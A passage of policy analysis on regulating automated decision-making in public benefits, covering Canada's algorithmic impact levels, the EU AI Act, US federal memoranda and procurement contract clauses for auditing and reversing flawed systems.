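With 62 mitigation points: 95 × 0.85 = 80.75, and 80.75 ÷ 169 = 48%, which is Level II

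With 61 mitigation points: no deduction, so 56%, which is Level III

A one-point difference therefore determines whether a person has to make the decision. The same can happen to any project with a raw score between 51% and about 59%. For raw scores between 76% and about 88%, the deduction moves a project from Level IV to Level III, so it no longer needs Treasury Board approval.

At Level II, the agency would still need one peer reviewer, a public notice and an explanation for everyone whose benefit it stopped. But it would no longer need a person to make the final decision or to be involved at required points earlier in the process. It would also no longer need to provide recurring training on the system's technical side or get the deputy head's approval.

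If the agency used this freedom to stop payments automatically, all 4,400 claimants with mistaken flags would lose money, including 3,520 whom careful reviewers would have cleared. An audit trail and an appeal process would help some of these people later, but neither would prevent the initial loss, as an official could by asking for a payslip before the money stops.

The deduction sensibly rewards a department for doing more than its level requires. But faster approval or less paperwork would be a better reward for good mitigation than removing the reviewer.

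### Does mitigation alter the level?

The page that explains the deduction also states that implementing mitigation measures "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project". This refers to the measures that the directive requires once the level is known, so it doesn't contradict the deduction. A department with a Level III project must give officials the final decision, but it can't then reclassify the project as Level II for having done so. It can change the level only by completing a new assessment.

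The mitigation questions come earlier, and their answers help to set the level. The two are hard to keep apart in practice because a department completes the questionnaire twice. The agency might start at Level III with 50 mitigation points, consult claimants and improve its audit trail during the project, and reach Level II with 62 points before launch. A new assessment changes the level, as the rule requires, but only because the agency added mitigation measures.

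The questionnaire partly limits this. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a question about whether the system makes the decision or only supports an official. If the agency dropped its reviewers, it would have to change that answer and update the assessment, which might add risk points. The agency has 95 points and room for about five more, because a project with 101 stays at Level III even after the deduction.

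### Irreversible decisions at Level II

A Level II decision is defined as one whose effects are likely to be reversible, but the score doesn't guarantee this. Someone could give the worst possible answer to every question about impact, covering rights, dignity, health, income and reversibility, and still get only 52 of 169 points, or 31%, which is well within Level II.

The example is extreme, because no real system would score zero on everything else. But even a system that also got full points for the project and the decision would total only 82, or 49%. A system needs about 86 points to reach Level III, so at least 34 must come from outside the impact questions. The questions about data can add 55 points, more than the impact questions can.

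The tool adds up several kinds of risk, including leaks of personal data and mistakes hidden by an unexplainable algorithm. Both deserve attention, but adding up the scores lets a good answer in one area make up for a bad one in another. A department that builds simple software from a single well-kept file has fewer things to go wrong, but if it permanently ends someone's disability support by mistake, the harm to that person is just as severe.

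One question covers reversibility, with four answers ranging from "reversible" to "irreversible", and another covers how long the effects could last. If the four reversibility answers were worth one to four points, changing the answer from "reversible" to "irreversible" would add three points, less than 2% of the total.

Departments could also answer this question in very different ways. The benefits agency could call a stopped payment "reversible" because it can always pay the arrears, or "difficult to reverse" because claimants might lose their homes in the meantime. The instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer, so an agency that has never looked into what happens to people after it stops their money would choose that option. A cautious rule would tell departments to choose the highest-scoring option instead.

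Peer review provides some protection against scoring errors. Reviewers should first check the department's answers against the evidence and confirm the impact level. If the assessment needs correcting, they should discuss the problem with the department before continuing. But Level I systems get no peer review, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I avoids the check most likely to expose the mistake.

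The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists a machine learning model for employment insurance with a low score of 30 risk points under an older version of the assessment tool. This placed the model at Level I, so the department did not need to arrange a peer review or notify claimants. The model helps put active claims first in officers' workload, which may well be harmless for most people. But it could mean a longer wait for someone whose file comes later, and no outsider had to confirm that this effect was small.

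The World Privacy Forum (2024), a US research group, warns more generally that scores from such tools can create risks when people misread them or use them incorrectly. A figure like 48% depends on how somebody weighted the questions, even though it looks like a measurement of danger.

The government could fix the worst of this by setting minimum levels. Any system whose effects are difficult to reverse would start at Level III, and any system with irreversible effects would start at Level IV, regardless of its total score. The scoring would then match the directive's own definitions. But departments would also have a stronger reason to answer "likely reversible", so someone outside the department would have to check that answer for every system, including those at Level I.

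### Proportionality in the questionnaire

The assessment covers parts of the proportionality test. Departments must describe what clients need, estimate how well the system will meet those needs and state whether they considered a process without automation. If they did, they explain why they preferred to automate.

None of these answers can stop a project. The benefits agency could admit that it had never considered a clearer form and still go ahead with the system. One question is about what would happen without the system, and the listed answers are that the service would be impossible, late, too expensive, worse or below its targets. An agency that expects no great loss has to write that under "other". Treasury Board ministers could refuse to approve a Level IV system, but the directive doesn't set a score at which a system becomes unacceptable.

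The question about alternatives would be more useful to the agency if it had to attach evidence to its answer. A peer reviewer could then examine, for example, the results of a trial of the new form, including the number of wrong claims it prevented.

### Exemptions and compliance in Canada

The directive binds about 97 institutions, according to the official guide. The Canada Revenue Agency isn't among them, because the statute that created the agency excludes it. Button calls the agency one of the country's largest users of automated decision-making software. It also pays the Canada child benefit, so a Canadian version of HMRC's exercise with airline data would probably fall outside the directive.

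Systems used for national security are also exempt, though the government encourages departments to follow as many of the rules as they can without damaging security. Other departments can ask a central review board for an exception, giving reasons that a senior official and their chief information officer have approved. The guide does not require them to publish the request.

The directive exempts tests that affect nobody, such as running a model on sample files, but it covers even a small pilot if the results help to decide real cases. This is a sensible distinction. Under this rule, Amsterdam would have had to publish an assessment before its live pilot of Smart Check, but not before its earlier tests, which had no consequences for applicants.

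The exemption for simple calculations is riskier. The guide exempts systems that automate calculations or apply straightforward criteria from legislation, such as a minimum age of 18. An official could easily have described Robodebt's income averaging as a calculation, although it depended on a judgement that people's earnings were steady. The guide does cover rules based on human judgement, so a careful lawyer would probably have seen that the exemption didn't apply, but only if the department had asked for legal advice.

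There is little evidence on compliance. One count found published assessments for only 4% of the government's automated tools, which is not encouraging, though some of those tools may be exempt or older than the rules. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring systems they had developed or bought before June 2025 into line with the amended directive, according to both Button and *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on managing AI risk in Canada.

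The government enforces the directive itself, through the Treasury Board's secretariat, which also maintains the questionnaire. Button reports that official reviews of the directive have pointed out that nobody enforces it independently and that departments assess their own level. The 2023 text provided for consequences under the law on public finances, but the draft amendment deletes that section and roughly replaces it with two reporting duties. Before launching a system, departments would send the secretariat a summary of how it is fair, effective and transparent, and the secretariat would publish a yearly overview. The summary would at least give somebody outside the department a chance to object before a system affects anyone, but it is weak evidence that the system is fair because the department writes it.

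Officials who wanted to comply have also had trouble. A witness who had worked on the directive told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that people looked for the standard they had to meet and found that nobody had developed one. The benefits agency, for example, can't tell from the instruction "test for bias" whether precision of 5% for weekly-paid claimants and 18% for the rest is acceptable.

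### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their use. It prohibits some practices, places heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires transparency from certain others and sets few or no requirements for most of the rest. A system for granting or withdrawing essential benefits is listed as high-risk, whatever its score would be under Canada's impact assessment. Vendors can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people, as the benefits agency's model does.

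A list of high-risk uses is harder to manipulate than a score, because a vendor can't get a system off the list by adding an audit trail. It is also less precise, since a model that stops payments and one that recommends a small increase could both be high-risk, with largely the same duties.

The Act reaches further than Canada's directive because it binds companies as well as public bodies. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary on the Act, lists the vendor's main duties for a high-risk system. These include managing risks, controlling data quality, documenting the system, enabling logs and human oversight, and registering the system in an EU database.

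Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public authorities, and companies that use a high-risk system to judge creditworthiness or price certain insurance, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it may affect, how it could harm those people and how staff will oversee it. They must also set out what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. A private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants generally doesn't have to do this, although hiring is on the high-risk list.

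The last item is the closest Article 27 comes to reversibility. The benefits agency could use it to commit to 28 days' notice and continued payment during checks, but the Act sets no minimum, so it could also write just one sentence about its complaints office. The agency must send the result to the national supervisory authority but does not need permission to go ahead. The assessment produces no score, and no finding obliges the agency to stop.

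Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the duties for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament had adopted its position in June in a resolution on simplifying the rules, *Simplification de la mise en œuvre des règles harmonisées concernant l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). The late technical standards were a practical reason to wait, but the delay still disadvantages the people affected. Over those 16 months, an agency that wrongly flags 4,400 people a year would wrongly flag about 5,900 without having to write an assessment.

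### Rules in other countries

The US government uses a single threshold. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued to federal agencies in April 2025, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train staff and offer a way to appeal. If they can't meet these requirements, they must stop using the system.

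Much depends on the word "principal". An agency whose reviewers accept every flag without scrutiny is relying mainly on the model, but it has an incentive to claim that the reviewers' judgement is the real basis for its decisions. Many employers made that claim to the UK's data protection regulator. The memorandum also lets an agency's own chief AI officer waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer has to justify the waiver in writing and report it to the budget office, but the agency that wants the system still decides whether it is high-impact and whether to grant the waiver.

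Australia's federal AI policy requires agencies to assess the impact of certain uses of AI. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) supplies the assessment tool and says it tested a draft with volunteer agencies in late 2024. It published its *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* in December 2025. New South Wales has a separate assessment framework for state agencies. The UK's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, advises officials to keep meaningful human control but doesn't set impact levels with fixed safeguards for each.

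Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework* (second edition, 2020) uses reversibility more directly. It suggests that organisations base the level of human control over a system on how likely harm is, how severe it would be and whether it could be reversed. This suits the cleaner's case better than Canada's total score, since good data handling can't offset an effect that nobody can undo. But the framework is voluntary and intended mainly for companies.

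| Rule | Proportional use | Auditability | Reversibility | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Questions about need and alternatives, but no answer stops a project | Mandatory records and, from Level II, peer review | Affects the level; departments must tell people how to challenge a decision | The department, overseen by the Treasury Board's secretariat |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Rights assessment for some deployers | Mandatory documentation and logs | Staff must be able to override or stop the system | National authorities |
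| US memorandum M-25-21 | Mandatory impact assessment for high-impact AI | Mandatory testing and monitoring | Mandatory route to appeal | The agency, reporting to the budget office |
| Australia's federal policy | Mandatory impact assessment for certain uses | Partly, through the assessment | Not a separate duty | Mainly the agency |
| UK *AI Playbook* | Advice | Advice | Advice | Nobody, as it is guidance |
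| Singapore's framework | Advice | Advice | A factor in choosing human control | Nobody, as it is voluntary |

The rules are weakest on reversibility. Several let people challenge a decision or let staff override an output, but none of the binding ones requires an agency to delay a harmful effect, keep paying during a check or look for other people harmed by the same fault. An agency could comply with every binding rule and still withhold €7.92 million from people with correct claims while it investigates.

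### The UK Joint Committee's criticisms

After a parliamentary inquiry, the Joint Committee on Human Rights argued in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the UK needs binding rules. The report, published on 14 September, draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. The committee calls the law "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some harms from AI, but none coordinates the others, so some people have no redress.

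The committee also finds that the law leaves powerful technology companies far too free to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. If a vendor's faulty update caused several hundred of the benefits agency's flags, the agency would have to answer to the claimants, even if it had no way to find the fault.

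Canada's levels wouldn't solve this, because they bind departments and affect vendors only through contracts. The committee proposes a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses, risk-based rules for others and strong sanctions. The AI Act comes closer to this proposal than Canada's levels do, because it gives vendors their own duties.

Its examples include prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Such examples are useful for revealing gaps in the law, but they can't show how common the harms are. A new regulator wouldn't automatically have the staff or access to find those harms either, as New York City's enforcement of its hiring law suggests.

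The committee asked the government to respond within two months, by mid-November. It describes the government's general approach as focused on the growth AI could bring, but credits the government with important steps on some risks, especially to national security. In July the new administration had given the minister for AI a role attending cabinet, which the committee welcomed as an opportunity to combine growth with respect for rights.

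### Do these rules slow useful services?

People who want lighter rules have a reasonable case. Canada's peer review guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review alone, and some delays hurt the people the rules are meant to protect. Suppose the benefits agency builds a tool that finds 2,000 claimants each missing €50 a month. A three-month review would cost them a total of €300,000 unless the agency backdated the payments.

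Button describes how Service Canada, the federal agency that delivers many benefits, has used tax data since 2013 to identify people entitled to an old-age pension and write to them the month after they turn 64. They don't have to apply. A rule that blocked this for years as a precaution would have done real harm.

Budget pressure makes the objection more urgent. Button reports that the Canadian government expects a deficit of C$78.3 billion in 2025–26 and plans to cut roughly 40,000 public service jobs. Departments facing these cuts will want to automate sooner, but they will have fewer people to fill in assessments and review flags. The shortage of reviewers is a reason to be more careful about automating.

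The committee replies that regulation need not compromise economic growth where organisations can use AI safely. That is hard to demonstrate, and it depends heavily on how well the rules are written. Vague rules are weak and slow to apply, because officials who don't know how much testing is enough can't finish it or prove that they have. It would take political courage to publish a limit, such as the maximum share of correct claims on which reviewers may stop payment, but then each department would not have to invent its own.

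Delaying a harmful system also protects people. If a three-month review persuaded the benefits agency to check claims before stopping payments, thousands of people with correct claims would avoid a gap in their income. HMRC's experience with child benefit suggests the same.

Grading ought to settle most of this dispute by letting harmless services through quickly, but Canada's score may not do so reliably. For example, the tool for finding missing payments might use sensitive data from many registers and score 45 points for data, 8 for impact and 25 for everything else. A second system that uses a few simple facts to end disability support permanently might score 10 for data, 52 for impact and 16 for everything else. Both total 78 points, or 46%, which puts them at Level II. The payments tool would have to wait for a peer review, while the disability system could operate without a person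 making the final decision. If the questionnaire gave separate scores for data and for impact on people, the data score could determine the privacy safeguards and the impact score could determine who has to make the decision.

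## Putting the norms into purchasing contracts

Canada's directive and US memorandum M-25-21 bind the agency that uses a system, not the company that built it. If the benefits agency buys its model, the vendor holds the model file, may well keep the logs on its own servers, and can change both. The agency can inspect or undo only what the contract allows. The AI Act will give vendors duties from December 2027, but it sets no deadline for restoring an earlier version and doesn't specify who pays to recheck old cases.

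If the vendor refuses to change how the model compares income, the model will keep wrongly flagging people who are paid weekly. The agency can still raise the threshold for that group, which might reduce the number of weekly-paid claimants flagged from 2,400 to 650. That is 3.25% of the group, the same rate as for monthly-paid claimants. But if the fifth payday distorts the highest scores as much as the rest, precision would still be 5% for weekly-paid claimants and 18% for monthly-paid claimants. The agency would also miss about 87 wrong claims that it used to find.

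In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested how much unfairness a buyer can correct when the vendor has locked the model. They simulated this with a research model that predicts which students will finish their programmes, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They tried six published methods for making the system fairer without changing the model. The methods moved mistakes from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already better off, because the team's versions used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. The study covers one college and a simulated contract, so other methods or data might do better. Still, a buyer shouldn't count on being able to fix problems later if the contract didn't address them.

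### From the need to the exit

| Stage | What the benefits agency should settle | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the need | Which errors it wants to find, and whether a clearer form would prevent them | Proportional use |
| Market questions | Which vendors can supply logs, test access and old versions | Auditability, reversibility |
| Tender criteria | Which of these a bidder must offer to be considered at all | Auditability, reversibility |
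| Trial | How precise the model is on the agency's own claims, by group | Proportional use |
| Contract | Purpose, access, notice, exit, and who pays for mistakes | All three |
| Acceptance | Whether a replay of sample decisions and a switch to an older version both work | Auditability, reversibility |
| Updates | Whether each new version passes the same tests as the first | All three |
| Exit | Who keeps the data, logs and old versions that open appeals need | Auditability, reversibility |

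An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) found that cities often had to sign a contract before they could use a system, and seldom renegotiated it. Several employees regretted the terms only after launch, when harm became apparent.

Written questions to vendors are an easy first step, but the answers often leave out information an agency needs. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public bodies, mostly US state and local governments, asks vendors to fill in a "FactSheet" of 23 open questions. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets. Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for. But 22 of the 39 FactSheets disclosed little or nothing about training data, and 21 gave no performance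 results, although 18 of those 21 mentioned a way of measuring performance. One vendor wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that a FactSheet can start a conversation but can't replace testing or an audit. An agency can use a vague answer to decide what to ask next.

When an agency scores tenders by adding up points, a bid that promises no audit access can still win. In one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, evaluators scored each bid on several criteria. Suppose the benefits agency gives up to 60 points for price, 30 for quality and 10 for audit access. Vendor A gets 60, 25 and 0, and Vendor B gets 48, 26 and 10. A wins by 85 to 84 without offering any access. The agency can avoid this by making access a condition of bidding and awarding points only for what goes beyond it.

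Buyers should test an AI system before they award the contract. The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, tells US federal agencies to test proposed systems as far as practicable before choosing one. When agencies carry out independent evaluations during the contract, they must use data they have defined themselves, and the vendor should not have access to it. Otherwise the vendor could tune its model to the test. The benefits agency could use settled claims, as long as it includes some from its random checks and not only claims that an earlier model flagged. By contrast, Tennison reports that UK public bodies often lack the collections of questions with good answers they would need to judge a language model.

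Once the agency accepts the system, it can no longer easily withhold money. It could therefore hold back the final instalment until its own staff have replayed 100 decisions and switched the system to an older version and back.

### Texts that buyers can use

A public body can attach the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) to its main contract as a schedule, instead of drafting all the terms itself. The clauses build on standard terms that Amsterdam wrote for its own purchases of algorithms. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page also offers a light version for systems that are not high-risk, and a commentary. The clauses are voluntary, and the Commission calls them a working document, not its official position. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar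 Sanchez-Graells considers the 2025 update minor and finds that the commentary does little to explain how to fit the clauses into a full contract.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also publishes model clauses. In 2025, the engineering association IEEE issued IEEE 3119, a standard on the process of buying AI for government. In the United States, M-25-22 sets out what agencies' contracts must cover and has applied to new tenders since the end of September 2025. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, added a ready-made clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause covers only large language models, so it would apply to a tool that summarises claims but not to the benefits agency's scoring model.

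| | EU model clauses | Canada's directive (2023 text) | M-25-22 | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and audit | Yearly audit, by outsiders if the buyer wishes | Access for a specific audit, investigation or court case | Regular testing by the agency | Automated tests by the government |
| Records | Logs for the whole contract, then handed over | Every released version delivered to the department | Documentation, where appropriate | An audit trail that software can retrieve |
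| Changes | New documents after a substantial modification | No notice period | Agencies should consider requiring notice | 30 days' notice of a material change |
| Going back | No clause | Possible if the department can run the old version | Encouraged | Government may suspend use at any time |
| Exit | Data sets in a common format | Department keeps the versions it received | Protection against dependence on one vendor | Export in open formats, then deletion |

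### Clauses for proportional use

The EU clauses have the buyer describe the system's intended purpose in an annex, and they measure many of the vendor's duties against that description. *The urban right to AI* recommends that a contract also list prohibited uses. The benefits agency could rule out stopping payments automatically, passing scores to the police and ranking its own staff. But such a list mainly restrains the agency, which won't enforce the contract against itself. The contract is more effective if it also requires the vendor to leave out the prohibited functions, for example by building no link between the scores and the payment system. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, proposes requiring fresh authorisation for any new use of a system.

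Most texts limit what the vendor may do with the agency's data. The EU clauses let the vendor use the data only to perform the contract unless the buyer agrees otherwise, and M-25-22 requires contracts to permanently bar vendors from using non-public data to train commercial AI without the agency's explicit consent. These clauses don't stop the agency from giving the model more data than it needs, so the contract should also name the registers the model may use and leave out any that add little.

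The agency also needs a break clause in case the model doesn't work. Suppose the contract runs for three years at €25,000 a month, or €900,000 in all, and the agency has decided to stop if investigators find fewer than 45 wrong claims in the first 500 flags. After three months, they have checked those flags and found fewer than 45. With a break clause, the agency loses the €75,000 it has already paid. Otherwise it still owes €825,000, and its managers will be tempted to keep using what they have paid for. An honest vendor risks little by agreeing to the clause, since a model as precise as promised would rarely fail the test by chance.

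The EU clauses contain no such right, so it has to go into the main contract. They do put a vendor in default for failing to fix defects found in an audit, but a model can meet every clause and still find too few wrong claims to justify the flags. M-25-22 calls for agencies to set criteria for retiring a system "where practicable". The GSA clause goes further on use by letting the government suspend a language model whenever it likes, as FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports. However, the government may still have to pay for a model it has suspended.

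### Clauses for auditability

Under the EU clauses, the vendor keeps the logs it controls until the contract ends and then hands them over. If the cleaner whose benefit the agency stopped in March appealed in September, her log would therefore still be available. The AI Act's six-month minimum would not have guaranteed that. The clauses make real-time access to the logs optional, but the benefits agency should choose it because it wants to replay each batch of flags the next day.

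Replaying a decision requires the model as well as the logs. Under the 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, a department that uses proprietary software to help decide about people must make sure it receives and safeguards every released version. The government must also keep the right to access and test those versions when an audit, an investigation or a court case requires it, and to authorise outsiders to do so, with safeguards against disclosure. An official hearing the cleaner's appeal could then run version 4.2 without asking the vendor's permission. This works for a model that can run on an agency's own computers. Companies that sell access to the largest language models are unlikely to hand over the files, so their customers have to rely on stored outputs and the right to send test cases.

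The audit clause is the most detailed part of the EU text. The buyer may carry out an audit once per calendar year or in relation to any substantial modification, and may bring in an independent auditor. The vendor must supply information, open its premises and let its staff be interviewed. The buyer may publish the conclusions. The buyer pays the auditor. It also pays the vendor a reasonable fee for its time, unless the audit finds that the vendor has broken its obligations. The vendor can't stop cooperating because of a dispute over the fee.

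The audit checks whether the vendor has kept the contract, not whether the system treats people well. An auditor who found a precision of 5% for weekly-paid claimants might therefore have to report that the vendor had done everything it promised. The agency can prevent this by setting a minimum precision for each large group in the accuracy annex, which the EU text leaves for the buyer to fill in.

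The other gap is timing. A substantial modification is, roughly, an unplanned change that affects compliance or the system's purpose, so routine retraining may not count as one. If the agency uses its yearly audit in January and retraining causes a fault in April, it may have to wait until the following January for another audit. An audit right that an investigation can trigger, like Canada's, would fill the gap.

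Some of the clauses that matter most to claimants are marked optional. One requires the vendor to help explain individual decisions and to supply what people need to verify how the system produced an output, including the source code. Another requires the vendor to cooperate in a fundamental rights impact assessment. An agency that decides about people's income has no good reason to leave either out.

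The GSA clause requires an audit trail of the steps a language model records, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. But the agency may not own that trail. Under the final text, the government owns the model's outputs, but the definition of outputs excludes metadata and logs, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). An agency would therefore be wise to copy the trail into its own decision records every day.

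### Clauses for reversibility

Agencies need to be told about updates so they can test them. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the GSA clause requires vendors to give 30 days' written notice of a material change, such as replacing the language model. The vendor has seven days to report a material change that makes the system noticeably more biased, less safe or less accurate. In seven days, the benefits agency's model would flag about 96 people, 84 of them wrongly, even if it were no worse than before the change.

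The agency could use the 30 days to run the old and new versions on the same 2,000 settled claims. If the new version changes the result for 40 of them, staff can read all 40 files and check whether the changes make sense.

Under M-25-22, contracts must let the agency monitor and test the system, but agencies are only "encouraged" to require that a vendor meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or return to the old one if the new one fails. The EU clauses require the vendor to correct a faulty system immediately but do not mention earlier versions. A more useful clause for the benefits agency would require the vendor to keep the last three versions ready to run and restore any of them within 24 hours of a request.

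Some vendors can't promise this, because their product depends on a language model that another company may retire. The GSA clause requires them to tell the agency about a retirement within five business days of learning of it, and to make their best efforts to provide the successor model. The agency should treat the successor as a new system and repeat the tests on it.

Neither the EU clauses nor M-25-22 requires a vendor to help with cases already decided, though the cleaner and everyone else whose claim was affected by the same fault need that help. The contract could require the vendor, within ten working days of a confirmed fault, to list every claim the faulty version scored and rescore them with a corrected version. It should also say who pays for the staff time. Re-examining all 1,420 stopped payments would take officials 710 hours, or €28,400 at €40 an hour. The EU text makes the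 vendor cover third parties' claims about intellectual property, data protection or "equivalent rights", which may not include a claim from someone who lost money because of a badly designed income comparison.

At the end of the contract, the buyer wants its data back in a form that another vendor can use. All the texts help to some extent. The EU clauses let the buyer choose a common file format, and the GSA clause forbids restrictions that materially impair a move to another service. M-25-22 tells agencies to start the handover as soon as they decide not to renew.

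The GSA clause requires the vendor to permanently delete government data and anything it custom-built for the government, including specially trained model weights and backups, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. This protects privacy but can destroy the evidence for an appeal. The benefits agency needs the old versions until the last appeal is settled, which could be 18 months after the last decision. It should take copies before the vendor deletes anything, or pay the vendor to keep them until then.

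### How cities buy AI

These clauses all assume that someone negotiates a contract. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 and concluded that cities most often acquire AI without a competitive tender. Staff pay for small subscriptions with a government purchasing card, use free tools, accept donations or adopt another government's existing contract. Some cities have no central check on purchases below a certain price. An IT director said there was little oversight or even knowledge of such purchases, while another city reviewed anything involving a vendor, including gifts. Price is a poor guide to a tool's risk, since a free tool that summarises claim files can omit a claimant's most important sentence as easily as an expensive one.

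Cities also acquire AI through products they already have. City employees described vendors who added AI features under existing contracts and refused to let the city opt out. Some employees couldn't disable AI features in software their offices depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker. M-25-22 wouldn't help a federal agency much with this problem, because it exempts common commercial products in which AI is only a component.

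When cities did negotiate, interviewees told many more stories of uncooperative vendors than of helpful ones. Vendors declined to break down accuracy by demographic group, to say whether they would train on the city's data, or to change their terms. One contract limited the city to five phone calls for support. A supplier of gunshot detection software provided no evaluation of the software's performance, so staff had to develop their own measures.

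How often vendors refuse is unknown. The seven cities were recruited through personal contacts and were larger than most, and people remember difficult negotiations better than easy ones. The closest thing to a count is that 21 of 39 FactSheets lacked any performance results, but disclosure was voluntary, so vendors had less to lose by withholding results than they would in a tender.

Giving one official the authority to reject a purchase may do more for an agency than adding clauses to its contracts. Rebecca (a pseudonym), a data chief in one of the cities, asked a vendor how well its model performed and was told that this was "proprietary". Because her city required AI reviews, she was able to reject the product. In other cities, the staff who reviewed AI had no such power, and purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

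Spending on AI contracts is growing. Mackenzie-Gray Scott puts the number in the UK public sector at more than 1,500, reportedly worth £3.35 billion. The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights objected that developers can pass liability on to deployers, and it wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it. Under that principle, a vendor would be responsible for a faulty update, and the agency for a queue that leaves reviewers 18 minutes per flag.

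### The vendors' case

Vendors have some good reasons to resist disclosure. The vendors Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed worried that whatever they wrote for a government could reach competitors through public-records requests, and small firms without lawyers worried most. Their methods are often all that distinguishes them. Many also build on a model from a much larger company and can't disclose training data they have never seen.

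Small firms can also be caught between two contracts they can't change. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to a federal department. The first draft of the GSA clause, from March 2026, would have required the company to vouch for its upstream model provider, whose terms it had accepted with a click. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, called that draft overly broad and warned that it could discourage them from using AI.

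GSA conceded several points. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists changes in the June draft, including a trade-secret exception to the documentation duties and a requirement to give vendors written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause. The final clause caps a vendor's liability for decommissioning costs after such a termination at 25% of the order, but still overrides the vendor's commercial terms. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, calls the final clause a significant improvement on the drafts, while an industry alliance says parts of it could still make it harder for companies to sell to government. It is too early to tell whether the clause will lead fewer companies to bid.

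Trade secrecy is a much stronger reason for withholding methods than for withholding results. A vendor can keep its formula secret and still let the benefits agency run 2,000 old claims through the model and count the mistakes. If an auditor needs to see the formula, the contract can provide confidential access, as Canada's text does. The agency could publish a plain summary and keep the technical file in a restricted annex, after checking that public-records law allows this. A vendor that depends on someone else's model can at least say so and list the facts it can't supply.

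The cost of an audit is also a fair objection, but buyers can share it. Suppose an outside audit costs €40,000 and the vendor's staff time another €10,000. For a small vendor with a €100,000 contract, the staff time alone is a tenth of the contract's value. This is a good reason for the EU rule that the buyer normally pays. For the agency, the total is €10 per flagged claimant. If ten agencies use the same product and commission the audit together, each pays €5,000, though each must still test the model on its own claimants.

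Joint purchasing also gives small buyers more bargaining power. The GovAI Coalition offers a standard addendum that requires vendors to plan for incidents and let governments monitor and audit the system. Most of the cities in the study planned to use only the parts they considered most important, which is understandable, but vendors then learn that the rest is negotiable. M-25-22 sets up a shared collection of clauses and negotiated prices, but only for the federal executive branch, so a city can't look up the terms or prices a federal agency got from the same vendor.

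When one government adopts another's contract, it usually keeps the terms unchanged, so a weak audit clause can spread as easily as a strong one. Agencies that share a model also share its errors. If ten agencies install the same faulty update, each needs the right to return to the previous version without waiting for the others to agree.
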